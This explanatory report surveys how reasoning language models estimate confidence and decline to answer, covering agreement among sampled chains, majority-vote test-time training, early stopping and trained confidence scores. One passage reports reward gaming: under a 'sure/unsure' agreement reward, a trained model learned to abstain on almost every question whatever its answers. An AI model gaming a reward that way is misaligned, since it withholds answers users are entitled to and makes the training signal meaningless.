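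| Measured agreement | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

BASC cuts the calibration error of token probabilities by more than half, but it ranks answers much less well than measured agreement does. Using reference answers raised the AUROC only to 0.732, so most of the loss in ranking quality comes from judging an answer by one chain.

To test abstention, the researchers declined the least confident 5% to 90% of questions and measured accuracy on the rest. The learned score raised selective accuracy more than token probability or stated confidence did, and the benefit of stated confidence levelled off once about half the questions were declined. These results appear only as curves, without exact numbers. The researchers left BASC on token probability out of this test because it ranks questions in essentially the same order as token probability alone, so it can only make the threshold easier to choose.

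BASC used 800 chains in total and was better calibrated than regressions fitted to agreement rates measured with ten times as many chains. Much of this advantage comes from the held-out curve, which BASC fits in a separate stage that the regressions lacked. Without that stage, BASC's learned score had about twice the calibration error.

The learned score was also better calibrated across shifts between languages and between datasets, with an average ECE of 0.110, against 0.175 for raw token probability. When BASC was moved between the two mathematics sets, token probability had a higher ECE with the correction (0.140) than without it (0.101).

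### What BASC guarantees

BASC's guarantee concerns agreement. Let C be the reported confidence and n the number of held-out questions used to fit the curve. If new questions come from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those n questions,

E[ |E[S | C] − C| ] ≤ K n^(−1/6) √ln(n/δ)

where K is a fixed constant. The left side is the average distance between a reported confidence and the mean agreement rate of the answers that receive it. The bound holds for any score fixed in advance, even a useless one. It also shrinks very slowly, because halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as many questions. The experiments with a learned score used n = 200, for which n^(−1/6) √ln n is about 0.95. Unless K is small, this says almost nothing about a number between 0 and 1, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight at this size.

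Calibration to correctness also depends on the gap between agreement and correctness, which cannot be measured from unlabelled questions. Even if BASC is perfectly calibrated to agreement, it can lead the system to give answers that lose points on average.

The gap between agreement and accuracy seems to be larger for factual questions than for mathematics. Agreement among 100 chains had an ECE of 0.037 in mathematics and 0.144 on the science and general-knowledge questions. BASC with two chains per question had a slightly lower ECE than its target on those science and general-knowledge questions, at 0.119, probably because a coarse score averages over questions where agreement is too high and others where it is too low.

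### Rewarding abstention when chains disagree

A developer could also reward "I don't know" whenever the answers in a rollout group disagree. No published study appears to do this with a reasoning model. An and Xu (2025) came closest in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, but they trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are not reasoning models.

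For each question, the model writes ten responses, each with a short answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". An "unsure" counts as an abstention. A small language model then groups answers with the same meaning. A response earns a point if it says "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if it says "unsure" and its group has fewer. If the answers split into groups of six, three and one, the six responses in the largest group earn a point for saying "sure", and the other four earn a point for saying "unsure".

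A model can earn this reward on every question, whether or not its answers are correct, by repeating one answer and always outputting "sure", or by varying its answers and always outputting "unsure". An and Xu anticipated the first pattern and added a reward for matching the reference answer. When they set that reward's weight to zero, the model showed the second pattern and abstained on almost every question. Their working method therefore also depends on reference answers.

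The next table shows results on TriviaQA after training on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions. "Reliability" is a combined score from 0 to 100 for still answering the questions the model got right before training and declining those it got wrong.

| Training | Qwen: correct | Qwen: reliability | Llama: correct | Llama: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | – | 68.4% | – |
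| Fine-tuning to decline questions with high answer entropy | 10.7% | 45.4 | 24.0% | 47.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same data | 41.6% | 72.0 | 47.3% | 65.0 |
| "Sure" or "unsure" reward, plus reference answers | 51.3% | 81.1 | 61.7% | 70.8 |

Fine-tuning on labels computed from disagreement made both models far too cautious on a new dataset. The "sure" or "unsure" reward did much better, but agreement may not be the reason. On Pararel itself, the share of correct answers rose from 44% to 52% for Qwen and from 49% to 59% for Llama, so the models evidently also learned something from the reference answers.

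A related study suggests that abstention labels need not come from reference answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) used token probability instead of agreement. They fine-tuned six small models to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where the model's own answer had the lowest average token probability, and to repeat its own answers on the rest. At about the same coverage, the researchers detected no difference in error rate between this method and a version that used reference answers to decide which questions to decline.

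For example, Llama-3.1-8B got 44.5% of its answers wrong before training. After training, it answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong, compared with 14.9% for the version trained on reference answers. Correct answers fell from about 56% of all questions to 32%, which is worthwhile if λ is above roughly 0.6. The recipe also trains the model to repeat its confident errors. Labels based on agreement would do the same whenever the chains agree on a wrong answer.

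*KnowRL* (2025) rewards a model for judging consistently whether it can do a task. The model judges each task several times, and the reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. On its own, this reward would give the maximum score to a model that calls every task infeasible.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses agreement to train a model's answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 chains for each question and treat the majority answer as the reference answer. A chain gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. To save computation, they update the model on only 32 of the 64 chains. They train on the test questions themselves, without using the reference answers.

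Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 51.7% to 69.2% for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which was already a reasoning model. The trained models can do better than the original model's majority vote because the vote improves during training. Six models gained 7 to 40 points on MATH-500 but changed by only −1.4 to +4.9 points on GPQA Diamond. This difference would be expected if the majority is wrong more often on hard multiple-choice questions.

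Many rewards can still be correct when the majority answer is wrong. If 20% of the chains give the majority answer, 10% give the correct answer, and the other 70% give scattered wrong answers, then that 70% still correctly receives a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", and it protects the model only while wrong answers are scattered.

### When training removes the signal

Suppose 60% of a model's chains on the earlier car problem give the wrong answer, 45 km/h, 30% give the correct answer, 40 km/h, and 10% give something else. The majority reward goes to the chains that answer 45. With GRPO's normalisation, each of those chains gets an advantage of about +0.82, and every other chain, including the correct ones, gets about −1.22.

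Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove where this leads when a KL anchor of strength β holds the model near its starting point. The best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), so its probability p becomes

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The table applies this to the car problem. The last column assumes the system samples ten chains and answers only if the vote share reaches 0.75, which takes eight votes.

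| | Chains answering 45 (wrong) | Chains answering 40 (correct) | Chance that the system answers 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 17% |
| β = 1 | 80% | 15% | 69% |
| β = 0.5 | 92% | 6% | 96% |
| β = 0.25 | 99% | 1% | nearly 100% |

Before training, the system would usually have declined. Afterwards it almost always gives the wrong answer, although it has learned nothing about cars. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan consider the sharper distribution useful because fewer chains are needed to certify the most probable answer. In this example, the number falls from about 60 to 8 at β = 0.5 and a 5% error level, but the certified answer is wrong. They also propose two rewards that sharpen the answer distribution directly, one based on the lead over the runner-up and the other on low answer entropy.

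The same process helps when the correct answer leads, since single chains then become more accurate. But it also removes the difference in vote share between questions where the correct answer leads and questions where a wrong one does. If the right answer leads on 70% of questions and training makes every group unanimous, accuracy is 70% and the AUROC of the vote share is 0.5. With λ = 3, answering everything loses 0.2 points per question, and a threshold on the vote share can improve on that only by declining everything. All chains in a unanimous group also receive the same reward, so further training on these groups cannot restore the difference.

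*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the majority reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with the majority reward and with reference answers. The vote share rose much faster under the majority reward, and accuracy stopped improving at about step 125, after the vote share had reached its ceiling. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the majority reward at first did about as well as training on correct answers. Later, the models became more consistent at the expense of correctness, with a risk of collapse.

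### Which questions get worse

The most detailed evidence comes from Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They followed individual problems through TTRL and classed them as "learned" if they went from unsolved to solved, or "degraded" if they were solvable at first but lost accuracy. These are the results for MATH-500.

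| Model | Learned | Degraded | Single-chain accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.2% | 53.8% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6% | 13.8% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points but learned to solve almost no new problems. It could already solve about three quarters of the problems, so training mostly made single chains give the answer that a vote among chains would have given. Most of the degradation occurred in the weakest model.

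The Llama figures call for some caution. If the model had ended up always wrong on 53.8% of the problems, its final accuracy could not have exceeded about 46%, but it was 52.1%. The model must therefore still have answered many of the "degraded" problems correctly some of the time.

On problems that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of early training steps and in almost none by the final third. Before the correct answer stopped winning, the majority answer often changed from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues use how often it changes, the flip rate, as a warning that needs no reference answers. When the flip rate falls, the model has settled on an answer, which may be wrong.

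Sampling explains some of the flipping. If 35% of chains give one wrong answer, 30% give the correct one, and the rest are scattered, the correct answer will win about 30% of majority votes taken over 64 chains each. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about prompts whose majority answer can change on resampling. With the car problem's 60–30 split, the wrong answer loses fewer than 1% of the votes, so the flip rate doesn't reveal the error.

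### Remedies

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, gives less weight to questions whose majority answer keeps changing. While the majority is still changing, other answers with at least a quarter of the votes earn a small reward, so a correct minority answer persists for longer. If one answer later dominates a question that was once contested, the method skips many of the updates on that question.

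| Model | No training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

These are average accuracies over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and AMC, another mathematics competition. SCOPE, a rival method that weights votes by the model's confidence in each reasoning step, did slightly better on Llama, at 29.6%. The share of degraded problems for Llama fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The largest reported gain, a relative 54% for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more of the 30 problems solved.

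TTRL-Guard can do little about a wrong answer that has a clear lead from the start. It gives slightly less weight to questions that one answer has always dominated, but these include questions where the dominant answer is right, since agreement doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

*RESTRAIN* (2025) treats every sampled answer as a possible label, not just the majority answer. When agreement on a question falls below a set threshold, it rewards none of the chains and penalises them all. This keeps training from reinforcing a weak majority, but a wrong answer with 60% of the votes may still exceed the threshold. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* proposes stopping training early or ordering the questions in a curriculum. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps the majority reward but trains only on selected questions.

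The main results for TTRL-Guard measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the vote share still predicts correctness after training. A developer who wants both the accuracy gain and a usable abstention signal could keep a copy of the model from before training and use its votes to decide when to decline. On the car problem, the old model's answers would still split 60–30–10, so the system would usually decline.

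Counting "I don't know" as an answer in the majority vote might also help. Because abstentions match one another while guesses often differ, the majority reward would sometimes favor abstaining, without any reference answer. But it would also reward a wrong answer that many chains share, and training could spread abstentions to questions the model answers well. Zuo and colleagues did not test this version.

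## The cost of sampling whole chains

A vote over ten chains takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. To use less computation, the system can ask for short answers without any reasoning, write one chain and redraw only its final answer, or write one chain and have the model state its confidence. Each of these methods misses some of the uncertainty that sampling several whole chains can reveal.

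### What each kind of sample can detect

Short answers show how unsure the model is before it reasons, so they can't show whether reasoning later resolves the difficulty. On Henry's bike trip, a model might guess 40 in most short answers but work out 25 in most chains, and agreement among the short answers would then support the wrong number. Short answers may still help identify hard questions. *Think or Not?* (2025) tracked the entropy of answers from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, as its reasoning progressed. When the model went on to answer correctly, the entropy was already lower before the first step.

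To redraw an answer, the system keeps the reasoning and resamples only the last few tokens, so every redrawn answer inherits any mistakes in that reasoning. If the reasoning has concluded that two stops are 40 miles apart, nearly all of ten redrawn answers will be 40. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut chains off at several points, told the model to conclude, and sampled eight answers at each point. At the last cut, three quarters of the way through, the entropy of the eight answers was low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

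Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured something similar from token probabilities. After RLVR training, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.52 in mathematics, close to guessing. On HotpotQA the AUROC was 0.72, the highest of all the methods they compared, so their statement that the signal also performed poorly there is true only of its calibration. On factual questions, the probability of the answer tokens can still be of some use in identifying wrong answers after the reasoning is complete.

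Sampling answers at many points along a chain shows how the model's answer developed. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) did this on AIME 2024 problems and found that the answers varied less when the chain's final answer was correct. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled five answers after each reasoning step and measured their entropy. Keeping only chains with steadily falling entropy raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at 73.7% coverage, while selecting by entropy at the last step raised it by 2.2 points. The method used about 1,500 tokens per question.

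The reasoning text also provides a signal that needs no extra samples. Singal found that the average token entropy of the reasoning ranked answers better than answer entropy did for both models that reason first. It still missed some confident errors. On POPE, 11 of the 34 wrong "yes" answers came from reasoning with lower entropy than the median for right ones. With a useless signal, about 17 would have fallen below that median.

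In practice, a model's stated confidence depends on the chain it wrote, though it could in principle account for what other chains would have concluded. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 confidence assessments of one fixed solution and, separately, 16 complete chains for the same question. The stated confidence varied noticeably more across the complete chains.

### Tokens and waiting time

Suppose a chain takes 5,000 tokens, a short answer 20 and a confidence number 10.

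| What the system samples | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten whole chains | 10 × 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Ten short answers without reasoning | 10 × 20 | 200 |
| One chain and ten redrawn answers | 5,000 + 10 × 20 | 5,200 |
| One chain and five answers at each of 20 points | 5,000 + 100 × 20 | 7,000 |
| One chain and a stated confidence | 5,000 + 10 | 5,010 |

These figures include only the tokens the model writes. A redrawn answer also depends on the 5,000 tokens before it, but the system can store and reuse its computations for those tokens.

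Waiting time need not grow in proportion to the number of chains, because chains can run in parallel. At 100 tokens per second, an average chain of 5,000 tokens takes 50 seconds. Ten chains run one after another take about 500 seconds, but ten run in parallel take only as long as the longest, or 90 seconds if that chain has 9,000 tokens. Sampling more chains can therefore suit a user who has a large budget but needs a quick answer, while a rule that saves tokens by sampling one chain at a time may be too slow.

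### Fewer or shorter chains

The simplest way to save computation is to stop sampling once the remaining chains cannot change the decision. Suppose the system allows ten chains and answers only if seven agree. If the first seven agree, the other three are unnecessary. If the first five all differ, no answer can reach seven votes. This rule makes the same decisions as the full vote, and it needs 7.4 chains on average when the model gives one answer 95% of the time. Running chains one at a time is slower than running them all at once, but running the first five in parallel recovers much of the lost time.

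Stopping as soon as the vote share reaches a threshold saves more computation, but it changes which answers the system accepts. An answer with an agreement rate of 0.6 has a vote share of at least 0.8 in 17% of samples of ten chains and in 34% of samples of five. A system with a threshold of 0.8 that checks after five chains and again after ten therefore accepts this answer at least 34% of the time. The developer has to calibrate the threshold with the stopping rule the system will use.

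Another approach gives better chains more weight, so that fewer are needed. In confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), Taubenfeld and colleagues have the model judge each of its solutions as 0 or 1, and take the probability it assigns to 1 as the score c. Chain i then gets the weight

wᵢ = e^(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(cⱼ/T)

where T is a setting tuned on a tenth of the data. The answer with the largest total weight wins. The extra step reads about 20 tokens and writes one.

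The CISC experiments covered nine instruction-tuned models, none of them a reasoning model, and four benchmarks. On average, five weighted chains matched the accuracy of 8.4 unweighted ones, and ten matched 18.6, so CISC needed 41% and 46% fewer chains. With the number of chains held equal, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.6% (relative) at five chains and 1.1% at ten. Accuracy rises slowly as chains are added, so matching even a small improvement takes many more unweighted chains. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found no significant gain from such weighting.

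Taubenfeld and colleagues evaluated CISC for accuracy, and its weights are poorly suited to abstention because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. If five chains give the same answer, its weighted share is 1 whether they all score 0.2 or all score 0.9. A system that may decline to answer should therefore keep the original scores as well.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepConf, which also stops weak chains early. The paper shows how much computation plain voting can take, using Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Raising accuracy from 68% to 82%, or about four more problems, took 511 extra chains per problem and 100 million extra tokens.

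DeepConf measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are on a few options, and averages this over a moving window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A chain's score is its lowest window average. For each question, the system first completes 16 chains and uses their scores to set a cut-off. It then abandons any new chain whose window average falls below the cut-off, and stops sampling when one answer has a large enough share of the weighted vote or the sampling budget runs out. The cut-off would let through the best 10% of the first 16 chains in the strict version and the best 90% in the lenient version.

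| Model, AIME 2025, up to 512 chains | Plain vote | Lenient DeepConf | Strict DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 323 million tokens | 142 million (−56%) | 49 million (−85%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 243 million | 161 million (−34%) | 114 million (−53%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (0528) | 401 million | 237 million (−41%) | 124 million (−69%) |

Fu and colleagues report that accuracy held steady or improved. Their best-known result is 99.9% for gpt-oss-120b, against 97.0% for plain voting and 91.8% for a single chain. That result comes from a version that completes all 512 chains before filtering them, so it saves no tokens. Even with the largest saving, the method uses as many tokens per question as about 78 ordinary chains. A developer who planned to sample ten chains would save nothing, since the method starts with 16.

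These experiments also measure only accuracy. The rule could easily support abstention by having the system decline when the budget runs out before any answer has a large enough share. But discarding less confident chains may also remove dissenting answers, so a share of 0.8 after filtering may mean something different from a share of 0.8 among all chains.

### Stopping one chain when its answers agree

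A system could stop a chain early once the partly written chain gives the same answer each time the system requests one. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 such rules. They generated each chain in full, then went back and requested an answer at regular points or at signs of a conclusion. The rules differed mainly in how many recent answers counted, from 1 to 30, and what share of those had to agree.

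The researchers tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, on three sets of mathematics problems. Before the tests, they set three standards, each with a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum token saving. The saving also had to be positive in most combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. No rule met any of the standards, but DEER, a method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all three.

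| Accuracy loss allowed | Token saving required | Loss of the best agreement rule with that saving | DEER: loss, saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.3 points, 28% |
| 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.0 points, 30% |
| 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.8 points, 32% |

Rules that stop a chain once its answers agree fail because asking for an answer forces the model to give one before it has worked it out. On one problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row, so a rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped the chain at token 256. The complete chain reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 chains on MATH-500, a rule of this kind stopped 1,477, and the answers at those points were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the completed chains.

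Two further measurements support this explanation. When Mo and colleagues changed the wording of the request but not the reasoning before it, the answer changed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the rule stopped on a wrong answer, and found that the model had settled on that answer in only a quarter of them.

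Requiring more matching answers before stopping reduces premature stops but saves fewer tokens. A rule that waited for 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of its stops (10.6%) were premature, meaning the chain would later have changed its answer. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and 16 preserved a correct answer that would have become wrong. With 30 matching answers, the rule saved only 8% of the tokens, and about 7% of its stops were still premature.

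The finding that no rule passed depends partly on a few problems. The selection set had only six AIME problems, and every combination of model, benchmark and seed had equal weight in the average. Losing one AIME problem in one combination therefore lowered the average by 0.9 points, almost the full loss allowed under the strictest standard. On the training problems, 478 rules met at least one standard. The comparison with DEER is more robust. On the training and selection problems together, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points at a saving of 28%, while DEER lost 0.5.

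The answers within one chain all rest on the same reasoning, so this result does not count against voting over separate chains. The study also did not test abstention, because every rule gave an answer when it stopped. Agreement may still be useful within one chain when another signal shows that the reasoning has finished. Mo and colleagues cite PUMA, a method that checks agreement only after successive steps become repetitive, and that removed about a quarter of the tokens without losing accuracy.

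### Abandoning a chain and declining

A system can also stop a chain and decline to answer when the chain is likely to fail. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that uses the model's internal state at each token to estimate the probability that the chain will end in a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, the system stops and declines as soon as this probability falls below r.

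With perfect estimates, this rule never scores worse on average than finishing every chain. But it can score worse than a rule that waits until a fixed point before deciding, because some chains recover from a bad start.

The experiments tested Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, which are not reasoning models, on mathematics problems. On the hard OlympiadBench set, Qwen2.5 got 43% of all problems right. When the system declined 90% of them, its accuracy on the rest was 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Phi-3's accuracy rose from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the best alternative.

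With an error penalty of 3, Qwen2.5's answers at that level earn about 6 points per 100 questions, compared with −128 for answering everything. Phi-3's answers still lose about 4 points, so it should decline every question. At 90% abstention, the system saved 92–95% of the tokens it would have saved by declining before it wrote anything. Training the network requires questions with known answers. The model may also be able to solve a problem even when one chain is failing, so the system could use the saved tokens for a fresh attempt, with the risks of asking again.

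Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, look for flawed questions instead. They collected 102 expressions, such as "impossible to determine", that reasoning models use when a problem lacks information. Every 250 tokens, the system divides the number of these expressions so far by the length of the text. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reasoning and can then decline or ask the user for the missing detail.

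One way of setting the threshold guarantees a limit on false alarms. The developer runs the model on n sound questions, records the highest density in each chain, and picks the threshold from the ordered list. With n = 99 and a 5% limit, the threshold is the fifth-highest value. A new sound question from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of producing a chain that exceeds the threshold. The guarantee does not cover how many flawed questions the system will catch.

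This method could catch errors that voting misses, because the expressions still appear in a chain where the model notes that the dog's weight is missing and then assumes a value. But the system needs access to the full reasoning, which some commercial providers replace with a summary.

### Training one chain to state its confidence

The main rival to sampling is to train the model so that one chain ends in a reliable confidence. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

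Y − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the best report is q = p, which earns p² on average. More accurate answers therefore always earn more, but the incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the average reward. Che and colleagues' similar reward avoids this by giving correct answers extra weight.

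On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLCR was about as accurate as with ordinary RLVR (62.1% against 63.0%). Its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.68, but the calibration error was still 0.21. The analysis and confidence raised the average response length from 92 to 249 tokens. This is a large increase for short responses, but adding 157 tokens to a 5,000-token chain would lengthen it by only about 3%. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was 0.09.

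A model can still be confident in conflicting answers to the same question, and a user who sees only one chain can't detect the conflict. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question outside the training domain, the average confidences in the different answers often summed to more than 1, even after RLCR.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that models write only a few different confidence numbers, so right and wrong answers often share the same one. Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The system reads the probabilities of both at the end of the chain and computes

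c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

Training moves c directly towards the average of the chain's own result (1 or 0) and the success rate of its rollout group. If two of eight chains are right, the target is 0.625 for a right chain and 0.125 for a wrong one. CREDO therefore does its repeated sampling during training. For mathematics, this took two passes over 9,500 questions with eight chains each, or 152,000 chains. A ten-chain vote adds nine chains per question, so it would add as many after about 17,000 questions, although training also requires computation to update the model.

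The table shows selective accuracy for Qwen3-8B on seven sets of mathematics problems. DCPO is a method that rewards the answer and the written confidence separately. The last column shows how many distinct thresholds the developer can choose from.

| Training | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 71.2% | 70.5% | 66.6% | 34 |
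| RLVR | 92.7% | 91.5% | 88.8% | 21 |
| RLCR | 95.2% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 15 |
| DCPO | 95.8% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 22 |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% | 372 |

At 80% coverage, CREDO gets 3.8% of its answers wrong, compared with 9.0% for RLCR. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, CREDO earns about 68 points per 100 questions and RLCR about 51. RLCR does no better than ordinary RLVR at 80% and 90% coverage, because its answers are less accurate to begin with.

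Part of CREDO's lead comes from more accurate answers. In the one training run with full figures for every method, its accuracy averaged 75.3% across the seven sets, against 68–72% for the others. But its confidence also ranks answers better, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.820–0.846. The main comparisons in both papers leave out the vote share. A fair test would compare one CREDO chain with a vote by an equally accurate model, and check how much a second CREDO chain adds. BASC works without reference answers but ranks answers less well than a vote.

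### When another chain is worth its price

Sampling another chain is worthwhile only if its answer could change the decision. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0, so the system should answer when its confidence is above 0.75. The first chain's calibrated confidence is 0.7, and a second chain would repeat its answer 80% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.56/0.65, or 0.86, and disagreement lowers it to 0.40. With only the first chain, the system declines and scores 0. With a second chain, it answers when the two agree and scores 0.56 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.29 points on average. At 5,000 tokens per chain, the second chain is worthwhile if a point is worth more than about 17,000 tokens.

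If the first chain's confidence is 0.95, a disagreement lowers the probability to 0.84, and the system still answers. If it is 0.3, agreement raises the probability only to 0.53, and the system still declines. The second chain doesn't change the decision in either case. It also doesn't help at 0.7 if wrong chains repeat the answer as often as right ones do, as they may when the question contains a trap. Extra chains are therefore most useful when the first chain's confidence is near the threshold and wrong chains tend to give different answers. Such a system would usually need only one or two chains, which fits Del and colleagues' results for two chains with stated confidence.

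Whether extra runs help also depends on the penalty for errors. For GPT-5 in Mehta's agent experiments, answering only when three runs agreed scored higher than a single run once the penalty exceeded about 2.2. With a penalty of 3, the two extra runs per question gained about 11 points per 100 questions, or one point for every 18 extra runs. With a penalty of 1, the same rule lost 17 points because it withheld too many correct answers.

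The choice of method can also depend on access. Methods such as RLCR and CREDO require a developer who can train the model and has questions with reference answers, but anyone who can send a question twice can compare the two answers. If the model lacks the fact or the question is flawed, searching or asking for the missing detail is more useful than sampling more chains.
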